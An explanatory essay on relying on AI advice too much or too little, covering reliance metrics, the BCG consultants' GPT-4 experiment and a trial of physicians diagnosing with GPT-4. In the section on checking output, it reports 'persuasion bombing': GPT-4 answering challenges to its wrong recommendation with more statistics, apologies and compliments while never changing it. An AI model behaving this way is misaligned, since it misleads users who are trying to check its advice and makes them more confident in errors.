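# Relying on AI too much where it fails and too little where it succeeds

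## What it means to rely on an AI too much or too little

Overreliance on an AI means following its incorrect advice when one would otherwise have decided correctly. Underuse, which some researchers call underreliance or disuse, means rejecting, ignoring or never asking for correct advice when one's own answer is wrong. Both errors can arise wherever an AI advises and a person decides. For example, a physician using a diagnostic program might accept a wrong suggestion about one patient and dismiss a correct one about the next. Telling that physician to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would reduce one mistake but risk adding to the other.

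Neither error is new, and *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both from ordinary machinery. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite error, rejecting automated controllers and losing the benefits the controllers could have brought.

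### Misuse, disuse and trust

In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named the two errors misuse and disuse, terms researchers still use. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can bias operators' decisions or lead them to monitor a system badly. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Rarity matters more than most people expect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive then have the disease. An operator who receives such unreliable alarms all day has some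 reason to start ignoring them, and will then ignore the true ones too.

Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a task without regard to how this affects the people who work with the machine. They argued that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, so the operator is not always at fault. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) summarised the research of the time as showing that operators often both misuse and disuse automation.

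Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which everyday language treats as the same thing. Trust is the attitude that a machine or person will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour, but any of these steps can fail. For example, an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on advice from someone they distrust. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) describe a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available.

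The distinction matters for evidence because it is much easier to ask people how much they trust a system than to observe what they do with it. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. One surprising result does not settle much, but using the questionnaire to predict overreliance would have identified the wrong group. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and similarly concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice.

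Trust still guides reliance, though, and Lee and See describe three properties it needs to guide reliance well. Their central term is calibration, which they credit to earlier work by Muir and by Lee and Moray. Calibration is the match between how reliable a person thinks a system is and how reliable it actually is. Overtrust leads to misuse and distrust leads to disuse. They add that trust also needs resolution, meaning that it should change when the system's capability changes. Someone who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution. The third property is specificity, meaning that trust should attach to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system.

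### Four outcomes and two rates

To tell whether someone relied on advice, a researcher has to know what that person would have decided without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore adopt a procedure from older research on human advisers. The person answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. When the AI contradicts the first answer and one of the two is right, there are four possible outcomes:

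- Correct AI reliance: the person is wrong, the AI is right, and the person switches to the AI's answer.
- Underuse: the person is wrong, the AI is right, and the person keeps the wrong answer.
- Correct self-reliance: the person is right, the AI is wrong, and the person keeps the right answer.
- Overreliance: the person is right, the AI is wrong, and the person switches to the wrong answer.

From counts of these outcomes Schemmer and colleagues compute two rates:

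Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + underuse)

Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + overreliance)

Relative AI reliance is the share of helpful advice that a person takes, and relative self-reliance is the share of harmful advice that they refuse. Both range from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. A high score on one measure is therefore hard to interpret without the other.

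Neither rate includes cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. If a physician suspects influenza, the AI suggests influenza and the physician then records influenza, the record doesn't show whether the physician relied on the AI or ignored it. Occasionally someone abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed, and Schemmer and colleagues doubt that this should be called reliance either. They also give an ethical reason for recording the first answer, which is that it matters whether an AI led a person to change a correct decision or the person would have been wrong anyway.

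Studies count overreliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies used Schemmer's approach, while another 10 used an older one that ignores the person's first answer and treats every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. The other two looked at whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. Results from studies that report "overreliance" are therefore not always comparable, and the choice of method can change them considerably.

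### A worked example

In an invented example, a person and an AI each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. Both are right in 63 cases, only the AI is right in 22, only the person is right in 7, and neither is right in 8. Alone, the person would score 70 and the AI 85. The person then sees the AI's answers and switches to them in 8 of the 22 cases where only the AI was right and 3 of the 7 where only the person was right. The person changes nothing where the two agree.

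| Who is right at first | Cases | Person ends up right | Person ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| Only the AI | 22 | 8 | 14 (underuse) |
| Only the person | 7 | 4 | 3 (overreliance) |
| Neither | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 25 |

The final score is 75, which is 5 higher than the person's score alone, so a study that compared only people with and without AI would find that the AI helped. But 75 is 10 lower than the AI's score alone, and 17 lower than the 92 that the person would have reached by resolving every disagreement correctly. Of those 17 lost cases, 14 come from underuse and 3 from overreliance. Relative AI reliance is 8 out of 22, or 36%, and relative self-reliance is 4 out of 7, or 57%.

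The older way of counting gives the same person an apparent overreliance rate of 73%, because they end up with the AI's wrong answer in 11 of the 15 cases where the AI is wrong. But in 8 of those 11 cases, the person had already reached the wrong answer alone.

The example also shows that the cost of each error depends on how often the chance to make it comes up. The final score is the number of cases both get right, plus relative AI reliance times the 22 cases that only the AI gets right, plus relative self-reliance times the 7 cases that only the person gets right. When the AI is much the better of the two, there are many opportunities for underuse and few for overreliance. (This counts every lost case as equal. In medicine a wrongly abandoned diagnosis may do more harm than a missed correction, or less, and the score cannot show which.)

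In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then could revise each answer after seeing one from CORA, an AI assistant that searches medical texts and cites the passages it uses. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When CORA was right and the physician was initially wrong, physicians accepted its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). When CORA was wrong and the physician was initially right, they rejected its answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). Although these rates are almost identical, there were 61 cases of underuse and 17 of overreliance, because the first kind of disagreement was far more common. These counts also imply that CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, and that the physicians would have reached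 94% if they had handled every disagreement correctly.

Chanda and colleagues then split the cases by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer. When physicians saw support, they accepted 76.9% of the helpful answers and refused 34.8% of the harmful ones. When they saw none, they accepted 34% of the helpful answers and refused 92% of the harmful ones. A feature that makes advice more convincing can thus lead people to accept more good advice but refuse less bad advice, and average accuracy would show only the net effect. The comparison is only suggestive, because the harmful side rests on just 48 decisions and the researchers did not vary the citations themselves.

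The rates also differ widely between settings. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants who received advice without explanations took only 29.6% of the helpful advice and refused 71.9% of the harmful advice, a clear case of underuse. Their caution is easier to understand given that the researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. This study differs from the dermatology study in its participants, task and quality of advice, so the gap between the two results has no single obvious cause.

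The four outcomes don't cover every case. A physician who never opens the tool is underusing it, but sees no advice and so isn't counted. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, that a conversation with a chatbot has no single moment of acceptance. The user may take one argument from a reply and reject another, and the chatbot may already have influenced how the user frames the question. In Raees and Papangelis's review of existing studies, 13 experiments measured overreliance and only 8 measured underuse, and 20 of the 22 tested novices, which makes the few experiments with working professionals especially valuable.

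### The competence boundary

Appropriate reliance means following an AI when it is more likely to be right than its user, and not otherwise. Whether people can do this depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues separate random errors, which follow no pattern, from systematic errors, which fall on recognisable kinds of case. If all errors were random, they argue, the best policy would be to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the user on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate. This also assumes that people cannot tell which cases they are better at judging themselves. When errors are systematic, people can learn which kinds of case the AI tends to get wrong.

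A user needs to learn the AI's competence boundary, the line between the tasks it does well and the tasks it does badly. Bansal and colleagues proposed a formal version in 2019, which *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) quotes. They define the error boundary as a function f that returns "true" if the model's output h(x) for an input x is correct and "false" if it is not. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) represents the user's idea of this boundary as a function m, which is true for inputs the user trusts the AI to solve and false for the rest. The user risks overreliance where m is true and f is false, and underuse where m is false and f is true. People build m from limited experience with a system, and a software update can suddenly change f while m stays the same.

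Average accuracy is a poor guide to the boundary because it combines cases from both sides. Suppose 80 of the 100 cases above are common and 20 are rare. The AI gets 76 of the common cases right (95%) and 9 of the rare ones (45%), for a total of 85. The person gets 70% right in both groups. If they know only the AI's 85% average, they have no reason to treat rare cases differently from common ones. Knowing where the boundary lies would let them follow the AI on the common cases and use their own judgement on the rare ones. They would then get 90 cases right (76 plus 14), more than they or the AI would get alone.

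Even this person would get one common case wrong by following the AI and one rare case wrong by not following it. These errors would count as overreliance and underuse, although the person followed a sensible rule throughout. Some researchers therefore object to judging reliance by outcomes.

Von Felten and colleagues built a real model with a similar weakness. They trained it to distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever on data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue. It was right on 95% of its training data, but on only 73% of a test set with equal numbers of each disease. The researchers then showed 46 lay participants 60 predictions from this model and 60 from a model trained on balanced data. Exactly half the predictions in each set were wrong, so participants saw the same accuracy from both models. On average, they followed 55% of the balanced model's helpful advice and rejected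 58% of its harmful advice. With the model trained mostly on dengue, they followed only 12% of the helpful advice and rejected 75% of the harmful advice. The researchers' explanation is that some participants noticed the tilt towards dengue and stopped following the model even when it was right; if so, they knew it had a weakness but had not learned which predictions it affected.

Some tools have an obvious boundary between what they can and can't do. People trust a pocket calculator to multiply and don't ask it for advice about a letter. The boundary for language models is irregular and hard to see. Researchers call it the jagged frontier, a name from an experiment with management consultants. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern as failure on tasks that people find easy alongside success on tasks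 that people find hard. For example, systems that could converse in dozens of languages have miscounted the letters in common words. A person who can do a harder task can usually do an easier one, so experience with colleagues is a misleading guide to what a language model can do.

In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues with 577 American adults, participants' overall willingness to use an AI tool depended more clearly on how often it failed than on whether it failed at easy or hard tasks. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid money to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when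 they were on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. These averages cover all the new diagrams, so they don't show whether people bid less on the particular kind of diagram that the tool had got wrong.

The boundary matters to developers as well as users. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) argues that an AI's accuracy affects the joint result only when the user is likely to accept its advice. In the invented example, a developer could raise the AI's score on rare cases from 9 to 13 out of 20, but the person who ignores its advice on those cases would still score 90. If the same update also made the AI get three more common cases wrong, its own accuracy would rise from 85 to 86, while the joint score would fall from 90 to 87.

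## Consultants using GPT-4 on tasks it could and could not do

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name. In 2023, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and researchers from four business schools tested how GPT-4, then the most capable model available, affected the work of 758 BCG consultants. GPT-4 made their work much better on one kind of task and less accurate on another. The working paper came out that September, and the final version appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026.

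### Two tasks and three groups

The participants were early in their careers and made up about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level. The researchers randomly gave 385 of them a product development project and the other 373 a business case. Everyone first completed a similar task without AI, which measured their baseline skill. The researchers then randomly divided each set of consultants into three groups. One worked without AI, one used GPT-4 through a chat window, and one used GPT-4 after receiving an "overview", a set of videos and documents on how to prompt it. Good work counted towards annual bonuses.

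The consultants were randomly assigned to work with or without GPT-4, so GPT-4 is the most likely cause of any large difference between the groups. But each consultant did only one of the two kinds of task, so the experiment can't show the same person relying on AI too much on one kind and too little on the other.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product project: share of parts completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
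| Product project: minutes to reach the last part | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Product project: rated quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Business case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Business case: rated coherence (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

### The product development project

In the project, consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. It had 18 parts, such as listing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple requests of this sort. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the parts on average than those without it (about 92% compared with 82%) and reached the last part 25.1% sooner. Business students graded their answers about 32% higher.

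Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) reported a quality gain of more than 40% in the working paper, which has the same title. They used two graders per answer in that version and three in the published version. The figures for completion, speed and correctness did not change. For the published version, they also had design students with footwear experience regrade all 18 parts. The students' marks were 36% higher for the group with GPT-4 alone and 39% higher for the group with the overview, so the gain does not depend on one set of graders.

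Weaker consultants seemed to gain most. In *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026) reports that GPT-4 users in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 31% and those in the upper half by 11%. The working paper had given 43% and 17%. These figures compare people's marks with their earlier marks on a different task, which exaggerates the difference between the two groups. Low scores are partly bad luck, so people who do badly on one task tend to do better on the next, with or without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also cite conflicting results from elsewhere. In a study of customer support staff, mainly the less skilled gained, but in one of Kenyan entrepreneurs, the stronger performers gained and the weaker ones did worse.

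Many consultants barely edited what GPT-4 wrote. For the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared each submitted answer with the closest reply in the consultant's chat log and scored the match from 0 (every character changed) to 1 (identical). The most common average score was about 0.87, which leaves room for changing only a few words. Consultants who kept more of GPT-4's text also got better marks. The researchers warn that someone might refine their prompts carefully and only then copy the result, so heavy copying doesn't prove that a consultant stopped thinking. It does suggest that accepting the output nearly whole was often a good strategy on this project. (It had a cost that was visible only across the group, since consultants with GPT-4 came up with ideas that resembled one another more.)

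BCG's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Generative AI* (2023) concluded that people mistrust AI where it could help most and trust it too much where it fails. The evidence for mistrust is thin. It seems to rest mainly on the finding that people did best when they left GPT-4's output alone, but the researchers didn't randomly assign consultants to edit the output or leave it alone. Also, 97.6% of the consultants who had GPT-4 used it at least once, so few refused it entirely.

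### A business case designed to defeat GPT-4

The business case concerned Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. Consultants had to tell its chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue, defend the choice in a note of 500 to 750 words, and suggest how to improve the brand. They had a spreadsheet of financial data for each brand and notes from interviews with company insiders.

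The researchers wanted a case that consultants would usually solve and that GPT-4 would get wrong if someone simply pasted in the materials. They built it in stages:

1. They started from the type of case that BCG uses in job interviews.
2. They made the spreadsheet look complete, so that a reader could choose a brand from the figures alone.
3. They put details in the interview notes that changed what the figures meant. Read together, the two sources pointed to a different brand.
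4. They tested the case and revised it several times, to make sure that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion even with the interview notes included.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the spreadsheet shows sales of the women's brand growing fastest, but a manager mentions in an interview that most of the growth came from one large order that won't be repeated. The figures favour the women's brand, but the manager's remark removes the reason for choosing it. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, GPT-4 processed the Kleding figures correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews. A consultant who checked only its arithmetic would not have found the mistake.

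The right brand was chosen by 84.5% of consultants without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4 alone, and 60% with GPT-4 and the overview. For the two GPT-4 groups together, correctness was 19 percentage points lower than without AI. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, describes the result as 23% worse performance, which is the same fall as a share of 84.5%.

### The effect of brief training

The overview group did about 11 points worse than the group with GPT-4 alone. This is surprising because BCG says the overview covered the technology's limitations as well as how to prompt it. The BCG Henderson Institute adds that participants did not challenge the output even after a warning that it might be wrong, but that can't be true of everyone, since 60% of the overview group still chose the right brand.

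The gap between the two GPT-4 groups is significant only at the 10% level, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large in up to one experiment in ten. With GPT-4 alone, 84 of 119 people answered correctly, compared with 75 of 125 who also got the overview. The 95% confidence interval for the overview's effect runs from a benefit of about 1 percentage point to a harm of about 22. This is good evidence that the overview gave people no useful protection, and weaker evidence that it harmed them.

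Other results suggest how the overview could have done harm. On the shoe project, consultants with the overview kept more of GPT-4's text and scored slightly higher than those with GPT-4 alone. On the business case, they finished about five minutes sooner. The overview may simply have made people more willing to accept GPT-4's output, whether good or bad. But it consisted of only a few videos and documents, so these results don't show what a longer course, like the one physicians took in a later study, could achieve.

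### Better writing in support of the wrong brand

Graders who did not know the right answer also scored each note for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. Consultants with GPT-4 scored higher whether or not they had chosen the right brand. Notes recommending a wrong brand averaged 5.3 out of 10 when written without AI. After adjusting for baseline scores and other differences, those written with GPT-4 scored 1.8 points higher, and those by the overview group 1.4 points higher. Correct notes written without AI averaged 6.0, so a wrong note written with GPT-4 would typically have scored higher than a correct one written without it.

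These estimates are rough, because only 105 notes backed the wrong brand and about 20 of those came from consultants without AI. The comparison is also affected by skill, because the consultants who went wrong without AI were probably weaker on average than those GPT-4 misled, some of whom might have written better notes anyway. Even so, a manager who judged the notes by their polish could not have told that the advice was wrong.

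The notes are also the experiment's clearest evidence that the frontier is jagged. The shoe project and the business case differ in many ways, including how the researchers scored them, so comparing the two gives only weak evidence of the frontier's shape. Within the business case, however, GPT-4 improved the writing and worsened the conclusion of the same short document. The researchers registered their design and main measures in advance, but not the idea of a jagged frontier. Their diagram of the frontier is illustrative and doesn't plot measured tasks.

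### Whether the consultants relied too much

Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the fall in correctness to overreliance. The experiment can't count cases of overreliance directly, because nobody recorded what each consultant would have chosen without GPT-4. Judging by the group without AI, about 84 in every 100 GPT-4 users would have been right on their own, but only 65 were. On these figures, GPT-4 led at least 19 in every 100 users to a wrong answer they would otherwise have avoided, and more than 19 if it also corrected some people's mistakes. Of the 35 or so in every 100 who chose the wrong brand, up to 16 would have done so anyway.

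Most users therefore did not adopt GPT-4's error. If GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand to everyone and corrected nobody, about 77% of the consultants who would have been right without it still answered correctly.

Some of the others may never have reached the right answer themselves, which is different from reaching it and then abandoning it when the AI disagrees. GPT-4 users spent 7 to 12 minutes less on the case than consultants without AI, and someone who pasted in the files might not have read the interviews closely. Better arguments against the AI's answer might help people who give way too easily, but those who haven't looked at the evidence need to do that first.

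It is harder to say whether these consultants were unreasonable. They could not have known that the researchers chose the case because GPT-4 failed on it. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that GPT-4 was so capable that they had difficulty designing a task on which skilled people would consistently beat it. A consultant who had found GPT-4 useful before had some reason to expect it to be useful again, and because the consultants did the baseline task without AI, they had no chance to see it fail on similar material. But they had the interview notes in front of them, the work resembled their daily job, and most of their colleagues without AI found the answer within the hour. They could have checked GPT-4's answer with little effort.

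One case also can't show how often such failures occur in consulting. The 19-point fall comes from a task that the researchers chose because GPT-4 was weak at it. Across an ordinary week's work in 2023, the average effect of using GPT-4 could well have been positive.

Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, doubts that the case has a single correct answer. That is a reasonable worry about business cases in general, but 84.5% of the consultants working without AI chose the same brand out of three, which would be unlikely if the choice were only a matter of taste.

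### What happened when consultants checked the output

BCG's chat platform recorded every prompt and reply. Steven Randazzo, a doctoral researcher at Warwick, and colleagues later studied the logs of the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for the business case. They found three styles of work, which Walsh describes in *3 ways to use AI*. About 60% of the consultants went back and forth with GPT-4 at every stage. Another 27% handed over nearly the whole task, and 14% did the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for narrow purposes. One of them asked how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. In *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that 44% of those who handed over the task submitted GPT-4's output unchanged.

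The consultants who did the analysis themselves chose the right brand most often. But there were only about 34 of them, and they had decided for themselves to work this way. They may have been better analysts to begin with, so the result doesn't prove that the same method would have helped their colleagues.

Randazzo and colleagues also looked at 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's output by questioning it in the chat. They call the way GPT-4 responded "persuasion bombing", and Walsh describes a common sequence in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. When a consultant asked for a justification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, its replies contained apologies, compliments and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of arguments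 for it.

The name suggests a motive, but there is no way to tell from the logs whether GPT-4 had one. Downes offers the simpler explanation that language models imitate how people respond when asked to validate an answer. Either way, questioning GPT-4 was a poor test of its advice, because it had already missed the point in the interviews and asking it again did not provide the independent check that a second analyst reading them separately could. A consultant could question it many times and end up more confident in the wrong brand, whereas rereading the interview notes might have exposed the mistake. The researchers did not assign some consultants to check inside the chat and others to check outside it, so we can't tell from the logs how much difference checking outside the chat would have made.

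These results are for GPT-4 as of the end of April 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that the frontier moves, and that a new model may bring any given task inside it. Developers have since released much stronger models, and one of them might spot the crucial detail in the Kleding interviews straight away. A consultant who learned in 2023 not to use AI for such cases, and still doesn't, may now be relying on it too little.

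## Physicians given GPT-4 who did little better than physicians without it

Many of the BCG consultants accepted a wrong answer from GPT-4. Physicians who tried the same model a few months later seem to have made the opposite mistake and underused it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave difficult cases to physicians with and without GPT-4. The two groups scored almost the same, while GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either. Other explanations also fit these results, and some don't involve physicians rejecting good advice.

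### Fifty physicians and six unpublished cases

Goh and colleagues ran the trial in December 2023 with 50 American physicians, most of them in internal medicine. About half were attendings, and the rest were residents, who are still in training. The researchers randomly gave 25 physicians access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Everyone could use their normal resources, such as Google or the medical reference service UpToDate. The GPT-4 group received no training in how to write prompts, and 29 of the 50 physicians used such chatbots less than once a month or had never tried one.

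Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written patient cases, and most finished about five. The cases came from a set of 105, all based on real patients, that researchers have used since the 1990s to test diagnostic software. Nobody had published them, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Goh and colleagues avoided very rare diseases and cases with only one or two plausible diagnoses. They also replaced terms that would give the answer away. For example, "livedo reticularis", which points to a short list of diseases, became a "purple, red, lacy rash".

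The researchers have since released one of the six cases, and The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes it. A 76-year-old man has severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walks. The pain began a few days after doctors widened one of his coronary arteries with a balloon. He feels feverish and tired, and tests show new anaemia and a build-up of kidney waste products in his blood. The correct diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, in which fragments of cholesterol break off from an artery wall and block other blood vessels.

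### How physicians earned points

Goh and colleagues wanted to judge the reasoning behind a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. They adapted a teaching exercise called structured reflection, in which physicians write down the evidence for and against each possibility they are considering. Physicians could earn points for:

- three possible diagnoses, with 1 point for each plausible one
- findings that support each diagnosis, with up to 2 points per diagnosis
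- findings that count against each diagnosis, with up to 2 points per diagnosis
- a final diagnosis, with 2 points for the best answer and 1 for an answer that was plausible or not specific enough
- up to three next steps, such as further tests, with up to 2 points.

The published scores fit a total of 19 points per case, with 2 for all the next steps together. If so, 12 of the 19 points were for evidence and only 2 were for the final diagnosis. A physician who made the right diagnosis and did everything else perfectly, but wrote nothing against two of the three possibilities, would score 15 out of 19, or 79%. A physician who did everything else perfectly but settled on a final diagnosis that was merely plausible would score 18, or 95%.

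Three experienced physicians graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Two of them scored each case independently, and if their scores differed by more than 10%, they met to try to agree. They also graded GPT-4's own answers, again without knowing that GPT-4 had written them.

### A small difference between physicians and a large one from GPT-4

The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without. After adjustment for differences between physicians and between cases, those with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 points. The result makes a large benefit unlikely but is compatible with a modest benefit or a small harm.

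The trial's estimate for the final diagnosis is even less precise. Physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of giving an answer that was at least partly correct, but the confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 4.0. GPT-4 may have helped them reach the right diagnosis without much affecting the total score. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2024) reports that physicians with GPT-4 finished each case more than a minute sooner. After adjustment, they were 82 seconds faster, but the interval runs from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower, so GPT-4 may not have sped them up at all.

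To test GPT-4 alone, the researchers refined a prompt over several attempts. They then submitted it with the full text of each of the six cases, three times per case, and didn't edit the replies. GPT-4's median score was 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than physicians without GPT-4, with an interval from 2 to 30.

Goh and colleagues treated this comparison as exploratory. It relies on 18 GPT-4 answers, three for each of six cases. Answers from one model to the same case tend to be similar, so three of them provide less information than answers from three physicians would. Six cases are also a small sample of medicine. GPT-4 probably did better than the physicians on these cases by this rubric, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

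The lead still caused alarm. In a commentary quoted in UCSF CoDEx's *New Commentary*, the physician Sumant Ranji recalls audience members asking whether they would soon be out of a job. Goh and colleagues warn against that reading, because physicians had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them up. Jason Hom, one of the researchers, makes the same point in Handler (2024), *Can GPT-4 Improve Diagnostic Reasoning?*. A doctor admitting a patient at 2 a.m. has to assemble the story from the patient, relatives and ambulance crew, and Hom calls that work messier than the clean cases in the trial. (Newer models' scores against physicians are part of the argument for the 2026 proposal to let AI decide alone.)

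Why physicians and GPT-4 together did not do better still needs explaining. Advisory Board's *Doctors vs. AI* reports that Ethan Goh told the Washington Post the researchers were "all shocked", because people in their field expect a person with a computer to outperform a person without one.

### Advice that physicians saw and rejected

Adam Rodman, a physician who helped design the trial, read the physicians' conversations with GPT-4. "They didn't listen to AI when AI told them things they didn't agree with," he told the New York Times. In the same report, Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic error in Rotterdam and was not involved in the trial, said that people are generally overconfident when they think they are right.

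Suppose a physician diagnoses the 76-year-old man with narrowed leg arteries. GPT-4 suggests cholesterol embolism and points out that the pain started soon after the heart procedure. If the physician reads this and keeps the first diagnosis, the physician is clearly relying on GPT-4 too little.

Rodman's account is good evidence that some physicians did this, since Rodman read what they had typed and what GPT-4 replied. But the account doesn't include how often this happened or how often the rejected advice was correct. Physicians who resist contradiction also avoid some wrong advice, and a handful of remembered examples can't show which effect was larger. Stanford HAI suggests that many physicians disagreed with GPT-4's diagnoses or didn't take them into account, but it infers this from the same gap in scores that needs explaining.

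Physicians sometimes change their first answer. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* describes an experiment in which physicians answered four questions about a patient with chest pain, consulted GPT-4, and answered again. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. Every physician consulted GPT-4 before the second attempt, so some of the gain could have come from thinking again, but many were willing to change their answers. Physicians may also find it easier to revise a decision about treatment or urgency than to give up a diagnosis they have already argued for in writing.

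Interviews suggest why physicians might reject a correct answer. In *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026) asked 22 physicians to solve three cases with GPT-4, then interviewed them. The physicians described themselves as a filter, using their own knowledge and experience to decide which parts of the output to keep. They trusted GPT-4 less because it often gave no references. This filtering works well when physicians know the subject. But advice is most valuable when their knowledge falls short, which is also when they are least able to recognise that unfamiliar advice is right.

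### Answers that physicians never asked for

Jonathan Chen, the trial's senior researcher, also noticed in the conversations that many physicians used GPT-4 as a search engine, asking narrow questions such as whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. He says only a fraction of them realised they could paste in the whole case and ask for a full answer, so the rest didn't see how good GPT-4's answers could be.

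A physician who asks GPT-4 for common causes of calf pain gets a general list. GPT-4 can't connect the pain with the heart procedure, because the physician hasn't mentioned the procedure. If the physician then makes the wrong diagnosis, that also counts as underuse, but stubbornness isn't the cause. The physician might have accepted the right diagnosis at once if GPT-4 had suggested it, and teaching physicians to paste in the case text might be enough.

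A later count supports only part of Chen's account. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, examined 95 completed cases from 22 physicians in the trial and sorted them by how much of the case the physician had given GPT-4:

- Copy-pasters gave it the whole case.
- Selective copy-pasters gave it chosen sections, such as the test results.
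- Summarisers described the case in their own words.
- Searchers typed short questions of no more than a sentence.

The two most common approaches were searching and pasting in the whole case, so more than a few physicians very likely saw a full answer. Siden and colleagues had expected physicians who supplied more of the case to score higher, but no approach was linked to better scores.

If seeing a full answer were enough to match GPT-4's score of 92%, the copy-pasters should have come much closer to it than the searchers did. They didn't, which suggests that something else also held them back. The comparison is weak, though, because physicians chose their own approach. They may have pasted in the cases they found hardest and used quick searches when they already knew the answer, in which case pasting could have helped a great deal without showing up in the averages.

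In interviews, some physicians told Siden and colleagues that they left things out because they feared a long text would overwhelm GPT-4 or make it focus on irrelevant details. One wrote summaries instead of pasting the full text, because pasting felt like handing over the thinking. Another noticed that GPT-4, given the full text, picked up details that the physician's own summary had left out. A physician who wrongly thinks a detail is unimportant will probably leave it out of a summary, and that mistake can then affect GPT-4's advice.

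### A better prompt than the physicians had

Goh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. They had refined theirs using published guidance, whereas the physicians had to write their own during a timed test. GPT-4 might therefore have scored 92% because its prompt was carefully prepared, and the physicians may have received worse advice.

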